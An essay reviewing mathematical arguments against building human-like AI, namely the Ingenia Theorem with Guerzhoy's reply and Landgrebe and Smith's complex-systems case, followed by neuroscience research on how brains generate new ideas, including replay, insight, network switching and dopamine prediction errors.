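Engineers who train networks without a theory of thought are relying on search to find the right program. Some critics argue on mathematical grounds that this won't work. A group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argues that finding a human-like program from examples would take an impossibly long time. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that the program would have to be a mathematical model of a mind, and that nobody can make one.

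### Dr Ingenia's problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. They make the job easier than it would be in real life by giving Ingenia error-free data and allowing any machine learning method, even one not yet invented. They also assume that human thought is a kind of computation, so at least one suitable program exists.

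Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. A string of *n* binary digits describes the situation, so *n* measures how complicated it is. In every situation, some behaviours are human-like and others aren't. Because computers have limited memory, there is also a limit, *K*, on the length of the program. Ingenia has to find a program no longer than *K* that meets this condition:

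chance of human-like behaviour ≥ (human-like behaviours ÷ possible behaviours) + ε

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing works 1 per cent of the time. The extra amount, ε, can be tiny, but it must not shrink too fast as situations get more complicated; it can shrink as 1/*n*<sup>2</sup> but not as 1/2<sup>*n*</sup>. With *n* = 100, 1/*n*<sup>2</sup> is 1 in 10,000, so a program that behaved like a person 1.01 per cent of the time would pass. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

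### How the proof works

Van Rooij and her colleagues claim that this problem is intractable, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem. "Intractable" means no method can solve the problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. If *n* doubles from 60 to 120, a method that takes *n*<sup>3</sup> steps needs 8 times as many, but one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps needs about a billion billion times as many.

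The proof depends on a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive strings of digits, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, fast program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to decide which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

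The proof then goes like this:

1. Suppose somebody had a fast method for Ingenia's problem.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats a coin, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there almost certainly isn't one.

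So a fast method for Ingenia's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. That contradicts Hirahara's result, assuming no fast method can solve NP-hard problems, even one that makes random choices and occasional mistakes. Nearly all computer scientists believe this, though nobody has proved it. The reasoning in these four steps is valid, but there is a dispute about whether the theorem applies to human behaviour.

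### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

They accept that a computer could think in principle, but quote Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and will be a "decoy" at best. They say the same of systems meant to reproduce only language, reasoning or perception. They also rule out assembling a mind from parts, as Goertzel hoped to do, because if people could make and join the parts quickly, they could make the whole quickly, which the paper has already argued against.

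They acknowledge that current systems can seem very human, but reply that anyone who thinks so has not tested the systems critically enough. They add that however much the systems improve, the systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations. But their own definition weights each situation by how likely it is to come up, so a program could fail in a vast number of rare situations and still pass easily.

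The standard that van Rooij and her colleagues set, doing better than chance, is also very low. Language models usually give a sensible reply to an everyday question, and a random string of letters almost never is one. The failures the paper cites, such as mistakes about unusual sentences, show that models differ from people, but not that they do no better than chance. But success with today's conversations can't refute the theorem, which is about how the resources needed grow as situations get more complicated.

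### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap between the theorem and the conclusion. Van Rooij and her colleagues call the source of the examples D. In the main text, D produces human behaviour, but in the formal proof it can be any source whose examples a computer could generate quickly. Step 2 needs this wider meaning because the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people. A method might learn human behaviour very well but fail on those examples, and then the proof would not hold.

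Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out things that computers already do. The mathematics would not change if you replaced human behaviour with the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet, a collection that researchers use to test image recognition. But a trained network did well at this task in 2012. The proof would apply even to the task of telling whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey.

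For example, suppose a box has 128 switches and a lamp. You can watch the lamp under as many random switch settings as you like, and then you have to predict whether it will be on.

In one kind of box, the lamp copies one of 128 switches. After 20 random settings of the switches, the chance that any of the 127 wrong ones still fits what you saw is about 1 in 8,000, so you can learn the rule in minutes. In another kind, a chip encrypts the setting with the standard cipher AES and a secret key, and the lamp shows the first bit of the result. A short program can predict this lamp perfectly too, but it has to contain the key. There are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible keys, and nobody knows a practical way to predict the lamp better than chance without the right one.

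No known fast method works for every box, because some are encrypted, but that doesn't make a box that copies one switch any harder. Guerzhoy makes a similar comparison with puzzles in which you mark many statements true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. These puzzles are NP-hard in general, but a fast method exists when each condition involves only two statements.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people rarely write strings of random letters. A learner can use this structure if it starts with suitable preferences among the possible rules, which researchers call inductive biases. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet looked for the same patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. A child learning to talk must also have some inductive biases. Nobody knows whether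 any bias would make human thought as a whole easy to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that one would.

Applying the theorem to human beings alone raises a further problem. For any single source of behaviour, some fast method prints the right program without looking at the examples, even though nobody knows what that program is. A proof of intractability therefore has to cover a whole range of sources, and this one covers a range far wider than human beings.

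Van Rooij had already stressed that the sources in the proof are not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to generate their examples quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this condition still allows gibberish and encryption. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, reported a more modest version of the theorem from a talk by van Rooij. In that version, learning a model of human thought from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This is much easier to defend because it doesn't cover a learner with a good inductive bias, which makes such assumptions.

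Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can encrypt messages, so human behaviour includes some things that nobody can learn. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper to do this, and that learning may become easier if the examples include what they write down. If the examples leave out the secret key, learning is impossible, but this failure is uninteresting because other people couldn't predict the coded messages either, and we don't consider them less intelligent for it.

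The theorem shows that no learner can rely on examples alone, whatever their source, not that human behaviour is too hard to learn. It also shows that a successful learner must start with biases that suit its subject. A theory of thought might supply those biases, but engineers might also find them by trial and error, as they found the transformer.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claim that a machine as intelligent as a person is impossible for mathematical reasons. They published a second edition in 2025, and Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, answer some of the objections. They reason as follows:

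1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings.
3. Nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
4. So nobody can make a computer with human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean something more specific than a complicated system. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists seven features of such a system in his review of their book for the journal *Dialectica*. Its parts come and go, and can change their functions. All four basic forces of physics act in it. A supply of energy keeps it from settling down, its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting, and small differences at the start can grow into large ones. It is also non-ergodic, the feature that Landgrebe and Smith rely on most in 2026.

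A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Ole Peters gives an example of a process that is not ergodic. Suppose you start with £100 and toss a coin repeatedly. Heads multiplies your money by 1.5, and tails by 0.6. After two tosses, the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. Their average is £110.25, a gain of 5 per cent a toss. But three of the four are losses, and anybody who keeps playing will almost certainly lose nearly everything, at about 5 per cent a toss.

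Developers test a neural network on examples like the ones it trained on. Landgrebe and Smith argue that success on these tests doesn't guarantee success on later examples from a different distribution. They think that in human life the distribution is always changing, so no set of training examples could be adequate.

But a few lines of code can simulate the coin game and calculate both averages, so a non-ergodic process can be easy to model. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the game is too simple to represent real complex systems. If so, something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model.

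Hume's point that past cases cannot guarantee future ones applies to people as well as machines. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But a brain has only its inherited structure and its past experience. If people can manage with those and no guarantee, a machine may be able to as well.

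### Does a builder need a model first?

If "model" means any exact set of rules, then every program trivially implements one. A pocket calculator implements rules for adding, but it isn't a model of a clerk's brain. But Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can make an adequate model of a human mind. The argument works only if a thinking machine must be a model in this narrower sense, and step 1 doesn't show that.

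Szczęch (2024), in a Polish review titled *Jobst Landgrebe, Barry Smith, Why Machines Will Never Rule The World*, writes that the book defines AI as applying mathematics to model the functions of the human brain. This definition makes step 1 look more convincing than it is, because it excludes any thinking machine that works quite differently from a brain.

A person doesn't have to write the model, either. Landgrebe and Smith accept that training produces "huge implicit models", and that language models' grammar is mostly correct, even though linguists still have no complete theory of grammar. So they are arguing that training can capture parts of human ability but never the whole, not that builders must understand an ability before a machine can have it. That may be true, but it is a prediction about training, and the mathematics of complex systems doesn't settle it.

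Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger argument against people who cite the universal approximation theorem. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a large enough neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as you like. Landgrebe and Smith point out that this shows suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The theorem also assumes a fixed function, and they doubt that human behaviour is one.

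They answer Deutsch's version of universality in much the same way. They don't deny that a computer could simulate a brain given the right equations and starting state, but a brain has roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles, and nobody could measure them all. This rules out copying a brain particle by particle but leaves open whether a copy could omit most of that detail. Evolution also produced brains without any such measurements.

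They add that even a perfect simulation would follow just one of the many courses a brain might take, so it wouldn't solve the problem of forecasting. But the builder of a thinking machine doesn't need a forecast, because a good idea from the simulated brain would still be good if nobody had predicted it.

Landgrebe and Smith also attack the test scores that companies publish. They cite an OpenAI audit that found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which makes a model look worse than it is. The audit's finding that models could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory supports their case better. They admit that none of this is evidence that AGI is impossible, because a bad test can't show that an ability is missing.

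### What reviewers made of the book

A reader who was looking for the best book-length argument against imminent, world-ending AI chose this book and reviewed it for Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*. Simon also found it important and original but was not convinced.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that people cope with complex systems such as the weather, and that a machine could do so only by using models that nobody can make. Simon doubts that people cope with hurricanes. If they don't, a machine can match people without coping with hurricanes. If they do, they rely on rough approximations, and the best of these come from computers.

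Simon also distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another thing of the same kind. Forecasters may be unable to predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, the builders of an AGI wouldn't have to reproduce any actual person. Simon admits that somebody still has to show that such a machine is possible.

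He also doubts that good enough approximations are impossible in principle. In general, nobody can exactly solve the equations for even three bodies attracting one another by gravity, but NASA hit a small asteroid with its DART spacecraft in 2022. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that an asteroid is much easier to predict than a brain.

They might fall back on the weaker claim that people are intelligent because they are complex, so a machine would have to be complex too. Simon sees no clear reason why a computer couldn't run a complex system. His example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It uses a grid of squares that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live square survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead one comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules are simple, but there is no general method for working out whether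 a given pattern will eventually die out. Simon thinks neural network training also has several of the seven features.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. They could call the Game of Life a logic system because its rules are exact, but every computer program has exact rules, so no program could then be complex, by definition. They would need a separate reason to think that intelligence requires their sort of complexity. The example of the brain isn't enough, just as the example of birds doesn't show that flight requires flapping wings, since aeroplanes fly without them.

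### What each argument would rule out

If the Ingenia Theorem did apply to human behaviour, nobody could train a program to behave like a person in a reasonable time using only examples of what people do. This would undermine the plans of companies that hope to reach AGI by imitating human writing. But a thinking machine doesn't have to behave like a person. Its makers could reward it for proofs that pass a checker, and a new proof is new knowledge even if no human would have thought of it.

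Van Rooij and her colleagues take the theorem further, saying that it holds whatever means Ingenia uses to produce the program, and that there is no way to automate "either the creation of minds or the explanation of minds". But the theorem doesn't cover an engineer who has information beyond the examples, which a good theory of thought or measurements of a brain would provide. It would therefore support a weak version of the necessity claim, that builders need something besides examples, but it wouldn't show that they need a theory.

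Landgrebe and Smith's argument would rule out every thinking machine that runs on a computer. It would then be true that nobody can build such a machine without first understanding how human thought creates new knowledge, but only because nobody could build one with that understanding either. Deutsch thinks we may be a single idea away from such a machine, but Smith said in 2022 that building one would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus (University at Buffalo, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world*). By 2026 he and Landgrebe doubted that the human mind could create that mathematics.

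Even then, somebody might make something that thinks but isn't a computer. Simon mentions neural organoids, which are lab-grown clusters of living brain cells. If one ever learned to think, its makers would not have needed a mathematical model of a mind.

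## What neuroscience knows about how brains produce new ideas

The human brain is the only thing we know of that creates explanations, so studying it seems a sensible way to learn how that is done. Deutsch thinks neurophysiology is the wrong place to look, but some neuroscientists believe they can already see parts of the mechanism.

### Why the problem might be tractable

Brains produce new ideas by a physical process, and researchers can now follow part of it. For a long time, scanners mostly showed them which regions were active. Now they can also train software to recognise the pattern of activity that occurs when a person looks at a particular object, then search for the same pattern while the person is only thinking. This can show which things the brain brings together and in what order. In Marr's terms, that is evidence about the procedure as well as the hardware.

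Engineers don't need an explanation of the whole brain. If the brain has a fast way of finding good hypotheses, understanding that one method might be enough, because computers already store and check information very well. Neuroscientists have done something similar before, when they matched the activity of certain brain cells to a learning algorithm.

Findings about the brain vary in how much they help someone trying to build a thinking machine. Some show where in the brain something happens, and others identify a correlate, meaning activity that tends to accompany new ideas. A programmer needs a procedure, a series of steps that a computer could carry out, and neither kind of finding provides one.

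### Replay of things that never happened

As a rat runs through a maze, different cells in its hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for memory, fire in different places. When the rat rests, the cells often fire again in the same order but much faster, which neuroscientists call replay. *Reasoning with programs in replay* (Veselic, Mohsen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which rodents replayed paths they had never taken, though neuroscientists had at first thought that replay only strengthened memories. If a rat has explored two adjoining parts of a maze separately, replay can join them into a single route. Replay can also run through paths in an area the rat has seen but not yet walked through.

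Schwartenbeck, Baram and colleagues (2023), in *Generative replay underlies compositional inference in the hippocampal-prefrontal circuit*, looked for something similar in people. They taught 30 people to build silhouettes from nine blocks by placing them on top of or beside one another. The nine blocks can be connected in at least 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> ways, too many for anyone to try them all. The participants then had to work out how to build unfamiliar silhouettes while lying in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a guide to brain activity. They had little time, but answered 65 per cent of the check questions correctly, which was better than chance.

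The researchers wanted to know whether the brain represents a silhouette as a set of parts in particular positions. Suppose WX means block W on top of block X, and the brain's pattern for it is the pattern for "W on top" plus the pattern for "X underneath". Then you can do arithmetic with the patterns:

WX − YX + YZ = WZ

"X underneath" and "Y on top" cancel out, leaving W on top of Z. The result should look more like the brain's pattern for WZ than its pattern for ZW, even though both silhouettes use the same blocks. Activity in the front of the hippocampus and in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, matched this prediction.

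In a second experiment, Schwartenbeck and colleagues used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head and can time brain activity to thousandths of a second. While 20 people worked on similar puzzles, the patterns of brain activity for individual blocks appeared in rapid sequences, each corresponding to a possible arrangement. The sequences began with blocks whose positions were easy to predict, moved on to uncertain ones and gradually converged on the right answer. The researchers interpret each sequence as a hypothesis.

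In a preprint, Veselic and colleagues made the task more like reasoning. They taught 29 people to associate each of 12 objects with an instruction about a cartoon face. Some instructions changed the face, for example by swapping its hat, and others sent the person to a different object depending on what the face looked like. The participants then had up to 20 seconds to mentally run a program they had never seen. Their brains replayed the objects on the correct path about 80 milliseconds apart, but only in trials where they went on to answer correctly. The less accurate participants also replayed wrong paths. A pattern for each object's instruction appeared about 60 milliseconds after the pattern for the object itself.

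This is the closest that neuroscientists have come to a procedure for having new ideas. A programmer could write a rough version that would choose some familiar parts, give each a role, run through the combination, work out what follows from it and try another. Some researchers have already programmed a version. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025) describes simulations in which agents that assembled memories from building blocks could act optimally in new surroundings without further learning. The paper also reports recordings from the hippocampus. After an animal discovered a landmark, replay led cells to start firing at places away from it. When the landmark moved, replay built a new firing location at the same distance and direction from its new position.

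But the experimenters supplied the blocks, the two ways of joining them and an outline to check each arrangement against. Einstein also used existing parts, such as the geometry of curved spaces that mathematicians had already worked out, but nobody had given him a small set of parts that included it. The experiments also don't show how the brain chooses which few of the 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> arrangements to try. Starting with the predictable parts must help, but a programmer would need to know what makes a part predictable. Neither human experiment interfered with replay, so they don't show that people need it to solve the puzzles.

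### What changes at a moment of insight

Psychologists say that people solve a problem by insight when the answer comes suddenly and feels right. In 2004, Mark Jung-Beeman, John Kounios and colleagues gave people sets of three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and asked for a word that went with all of them (here, "apple"). When people solved a problem by insight, a burst of fast brain waves began above the right ear about 0.3 seconds before they reported the answer. The recordings showed when and roughly where the burst occurred, but not what the brain was doing.

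*Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity* (Becker, Sommer and Cabeza, 2025) got further by measuring what had changed. The researchers scanned 31 people looking at 120 Mooney images, which are stark black-and-white pictures of ordinary things such as a snail or a doorknob. Such a picture usually looks like meaningless blobs until the viewer suddenly sees how they fit together. Whenever participants thought they had recognised an object, they rated how sudden, pleasant and certain the solution felt. The researchers added up these ratings to measure insight.

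They then compared the pattern of brain activity half a second after the picture appeared with the pattern at the moment of solution. In two areas of the visual cortex that help people recognise objects, the pattern changed more when the insight was stronger. To test whether the pattern had come to represent the object, the researchers measured how similar the objects were to one another using two neural networks, AlexNet, which was trained on photographs, and Word2Vec, which was trained on text. The similarities between brain patterns matched these measures better after a solution than before, and the improvement was greater when the insight was stronger.

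The amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and the front of the hippocampus were also more active during stronger insights. Five days later, the odds of remembering a solution were about twice as high if it had come with strong insight. This advantage was associated with larger changes in the visual areas and more activity in the hippocampus.

The study locates where the brain changes from a pattern for blobs to a pattern for a snail, and connects that change with memory, but it doesn't show how the brain finds the snail. The participants also knew what snails look like, whereas someone who thinks of a new explanation has nothing like that to recognise. Becker and colleagues found that people who reported strong insights with the pictures tended to report them with anagrams too, which suggests a process that isn't limited to vision. It could also just mean that some people give higher ratings.

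The feeling of insight was an unreliable sign that an answer was correct. It was strong for 65 per cent of the correct answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. This fits Popper's view that a conjecture can feel certain and still need criticism.

### Switching between two networks

Other researchers study how brain activity differs in people who are good at having ideas. They focus on two networks of brain regions. The default mode network is active when people daydream, remember or imagine, and the executive control network is active when they concentrate or keep a goal in mind. *Default and Executive Network Coupling Supports Creative Idea Production*, a paper from 2015, explains that when one network is more active, the other is usually less active. But the two seem to cooperate when people evaluate their own thoughts, such as plans or creative ideas.

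In the largest study so far, Qunlin Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed resting brain scans of 2,433 people from ten samples in five countries. The number of times each person's brain switched between the two networks predicted their scores on tests of divergent thinking, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, but did not reliably predict general intelligence. The highest scores went with a balance between the two networks, so more switching was not always better. An earlier, smaller comparison by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2017), *High transition frequencies of dynamic functional connectivity states in the creative brain*, also linked creativity to frequent changes of brain state at rest.

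*Switching, fast and slow* (2025) connects brain activity to how people search their memories. When people list things that an ambiguous word makes them think of, some jump quickly between its meanings, while others stay with one meaning for longer. The researchers could predict how often a person did each from the connections in that person's brain. People who jumped quickly also tended to be better at finding a word that links three others.

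*New neuroimaging study maps the brain networks behind scientific creative thinking* (Setionago, 2026) describes an experiment in which Roger Beaty and colleagues scanned the brains of 47 science and engineering students while they made up scientific hypotheses. The students read about puzzling situations, such as an island where all the flowers are the same colour, and had to come up with a new but plausible explanation. This is almost exactly what Peirce meant by abduction. As a comparison task, they thought of synonyms for verbs. When the students were coming up with hypotheses, their brain networks communicated more with one another and less within themselves. This comparison can't show what makes one hypothesis better than another, because it only contrasts making hypotheses with finding synonyms.

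Some evidence goes beyond correlation and suggests that these networks help produce ideas. *Default mode network electrophysiological dynamics and causal role in creative thinking* (Bartoli, Devara and colleagues, 2024) reports on 13 patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. When the researchers stimulated parts of the default mode network, the patients came up with less original uses for objects, but not fewer of them.

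These findings give a location and a good correlate for the production of new ideas. *Artificial Creativity* (2025) proposes using the two networks as a template for AI, with a program that alternates between suggesting ideas and evaluating them. The paper calls the comparison functional, not literal. Programmers had already thought of this without brain scans, and the General Problem Solver was suggesting steps and testing them in the 1950s. They still need a good way of suggesting ideas, and the scans don't show how the default mode network does that. Even the timing of the networks' activity is unclear. *Neural dynamics during the generation and evaluation of creative and non-creative ideas* (2025) states that how the brain recruits these networks while people generate and evaluate ideas is "far from understood".

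### What AI has taken from neuroscience

The clearest example of neuroscience influencing AI is older than any of this work. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that each responded to an edge at a particular angle in a small part of the scene. Other cells responded to the same edge over a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in an artificial network in 1980. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained similar networks to read handwritten digits, and AlexNet later built on their design.

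In 2017, Demis Hassabis and three colleagues at DeepMind published *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, which argued that AI researchers could use the brain in two ways. They could study it for ideas for new algorithms, and they could check whether it used algorithms they already had. If it did, those algorithms were probably worth pursuing.

One of their examples was DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, which stored its experiences and trained on them again later. They compared this to replay in the hippocampus. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had introduced the technique by 1992 to make better use of a learning program's experience, and Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton didn't publish their influential recordings of replay in sleeping rats until 1994. Those recordings may have reassured researchers that the technique was sound, but they did not inspire it.

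In a 2023 proposal for "NeuroAI", Anthony Zador and colleagues called for large investments in research that combines neuroscience and AI. They argued that most of human intelligence rests on abilities we share with other animals, such as moving around and coping with a changing environment, which evolved over hundreds of millions of years. They therefore suggested an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam as well as a real one does. Sutton would presumably approve, given his views on squirrel intelligence. Deutsch would say that the test leaves out the only thing that matters, the ability to create new knowledge. Language models have since become much more capable without passing anything like this test, so at least some intellectual abilities can be built without first matching those of animals.

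It can be hard to tell whether an AI system works well because of what it borrows from the brain, as a recent example shows. In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence announced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. It has a slow module and a fast one, based on the idea that some parts of the brain work slowly and abstractly while others work quickly and on details. The model had only 27 million weights and trained on about 1,000 examples, yet they reported that it solved 40 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids.

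ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the puzzles, then tested the model on a private set, and it solved 32 per cent. When the testers replaced the two brain-inspired modules with an ordinary transformer of about the same size, the model did almost as well. Most of the benefit came from having it refine its answer repeatedly. That October, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung dropped the biological argument and kept the repeated refinement, using one tiny network. She reported a score of 45 per cent.

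Neuroscientists also use ideas from AI. Becker and colleagues needed AlexNet and Word2Vec to interpret their scans, and in the most famous match between an algorithm and the brain, researchers developed the algorithm first.

### Dopamine and the algorithm that came first

Temporal-difference learning is a way to learn what will happen later without waiting to see how everything turns out. It compares each prediction with the next one. Suppose an animal sees a light, then hears a tone, then gets a drop of juice worth 1. At each event, the learner calculates:

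error = reward now + new prediction − previous prediction

It then adds half the error to the previous prediction. (The fraction is a choice, and a smaller one would make learning slower but steadier.)

All the predictions start at 0. In the first round the light and the tone mean nothing, so the juice comes as a complete surprise and the error is 1. The learner raises its prediction at the tone to 0.5. In the second round, the tone therefore brings good news, an error of 0.5, and the learner raises its prediction at the light to 0.25. The juice is now only half as surprising. The errors go on like this:

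| Round | Error at the light | Error at the tone | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| After many rounds | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The surprise moves back from the juice to the light, which is the earliest sign that juice is coming. Nothing predicts the light, so it remains a surprise. If the juice then doesn't come, the error at that moment is 0 − 1 = −1.

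In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine-releasing cells in monkeys' brains. At first the cells fired in a burst when the monkeys got juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came before the juice, the cells fired at the signal instead and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, they almost stopped firing at the moment it was due. Peter Dayan, Read Montague and Terrence Sejnowski recognised this pattern as the error in temporal-difference learning, and Dayan and Montague argued for this in a 1997 paper with Schultz.

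AI researchers had the algorithm before neuroscientists found something very like it in the brain. Arthur Samuel used a similar method in a draughts-playing program in the 1950s, and Sutton published the general version in 1988, after developing it with Andrew Barto over several years. Sutton and Barto were also trying to explain how animals learn to expect food after a signal, and they built on a rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner had published in 1972.

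The same thing has happened since. In 2017, AI researchers improved game-playing programs by having them predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. Three years later, Will Dabney and colleagues reported that some dopamine cells in mice behave as if they expect large rewards and others as if they expect small ones, which together could represent such a range. In 2025, Paul Masset and colleagues found that dopamine cells also differ in how heavily they discount delayed rewards. But Huijeong Jeong and colleagues disputed the basic account in 2022, arguing that dopamine signals in mice better fit a rule in which the animal looks back from a reward to work out what caused it.

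The dopamine case supports part of what Deutsch and Marr say, because recordings of the cells made much more sense once researchers had a theory of what the cells might be computing. But that theory came from experiments and programming, without the philosophical advance that Deutsch thinks an AGI requires. It also covers only learning to predict rewards, and an animal can learn that juice follows a light without knowing why. Neuroscientists haven't yet matched brain recordings to a theory of how brains create explanations.

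### Turing's Wager

A more general doubt is whether anyone could work out the brain's procedures from observation. It goes back to a small program Turing had on the Manchester computer, which returned one sixteen-figure number when given another. He mentioned it in reply to the argument that humans could not be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person does. He agreed that nobody could write down complete rules of conduct, such as what to do when a traffic light shows red and green together, but people might still obey undiscovered laws of nature. If observation were bound to reveal such laws, anyone should be able to work out a simple machine by watching it for, say, a thousand years, and his program seemed to be a counterexample.

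The arithmetic supports his claim. The machine took up to two seconds to reply, so a thousand years of non-stop questions would give you about 16 billion answers. That covers only about one in 630,000 of the possible sixteen-figure numbers, and you would have to infer the rest. Even if each of the program's 1,000 units of storage held only one binary digit, there would be 2<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, ways to fill them, compared with roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

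Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, apply this to neuroscience. They read Turing as arguing that a complete mathematical description of the mind would take well over a thousand years, because the brain has tens of thousands of inputs and processes them in far more complicated ways than his program did. This goes further than Turing's text, which only warns against concluding that there are no laws. But the extension is reasonable, and if it's right, anyone who thinks we must fully understand the brain before building a thinking machine should expect a very long wait.

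Thwaites and colleagues think better scanners and faster computers won't help much in working out what the brain calculates, because there are too many possible equations. They accept that measurements inside the brain rule out many of these, just as measuring the charge on the Manchester computer's components would have helped someone guess its program. They also accept that supercomputers can test thousands of guesses a second. But somebody still has to come up with the guesses, and few people have proposed equations for abilities such as recognising a face. Thwaites and colleagues help to run a database of equations that describe brain activity, where three of the most popular searches are for "morality", "consciousness" and "ego", which nobody has managed to put into an equation.

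The last argument is weak. Newton didn't test every possible equation before he found the law of gravitation, and an engineer with full access to the Manchester computer could have read the program from its store, no matter how many other programs it could have held. The important question is how much we can observe inside the brain. An fMRI scanner typically averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons and several seconds, which is more like feeling the warmth of a computer's case than reading its store. But the builders of a thinking machine would need to understand only the part of the mind that produces new knowledge. Thwaites and colleagues themselves recommend looking for basic principles of how the cortex works, because these would narrow the possibilities for everything else.

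### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Scanners will improve. To test what neuroscientists could learn if they could already measure everything, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a computer chip as if it were a brain. They chose the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I computer and is almost identical to the chip in an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the 6502's surface under a microscope, worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected and written a simulation good enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

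Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. An instruction might be to add two numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that adds is made of simpler adders, which are made of logic gates with a few transistors each. A successful method should have uncovered at least some of this.

Neuroscientists often learn about a brain region from what happens when it is missing, so Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any of 1,565 made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Some of the others stopped only one game, which made them look like "Donkey Kong transistors", but they do basic jobs, such as adding, that one game happened to need and the others didn't.

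The researchers next looked for transistors whose activity depended on something outside the chip, as neuroscientists do when they find a cell that responds to edges. A few transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last dot displayed on the screen, but the researchers knew that none of them directly controlled brightness. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms much like brain waves, but these were only a by-product of the chip's calculations.

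Some methods did find real features of the chip. One tests whether past activity in one area helps to predict activity in another, and it correctly showed that the part that decodes instructions affects the chip's status signals. But when the chip ran Pitfall, the method missed the influence of one of the main stores on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Someone who already understood the chip would recognise these, but nobody else could learn from them how it computes.

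The same methods might work better on brains, which have many types of cell and whose regions may be more specialised than areas of the chip. The games were also a poor choice of behaviour. The researchers only simulated them starting up, and they admit that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. But the chip was easier to study than a brain in most other respects, since it was small, free of random noise and completely open to experiment.

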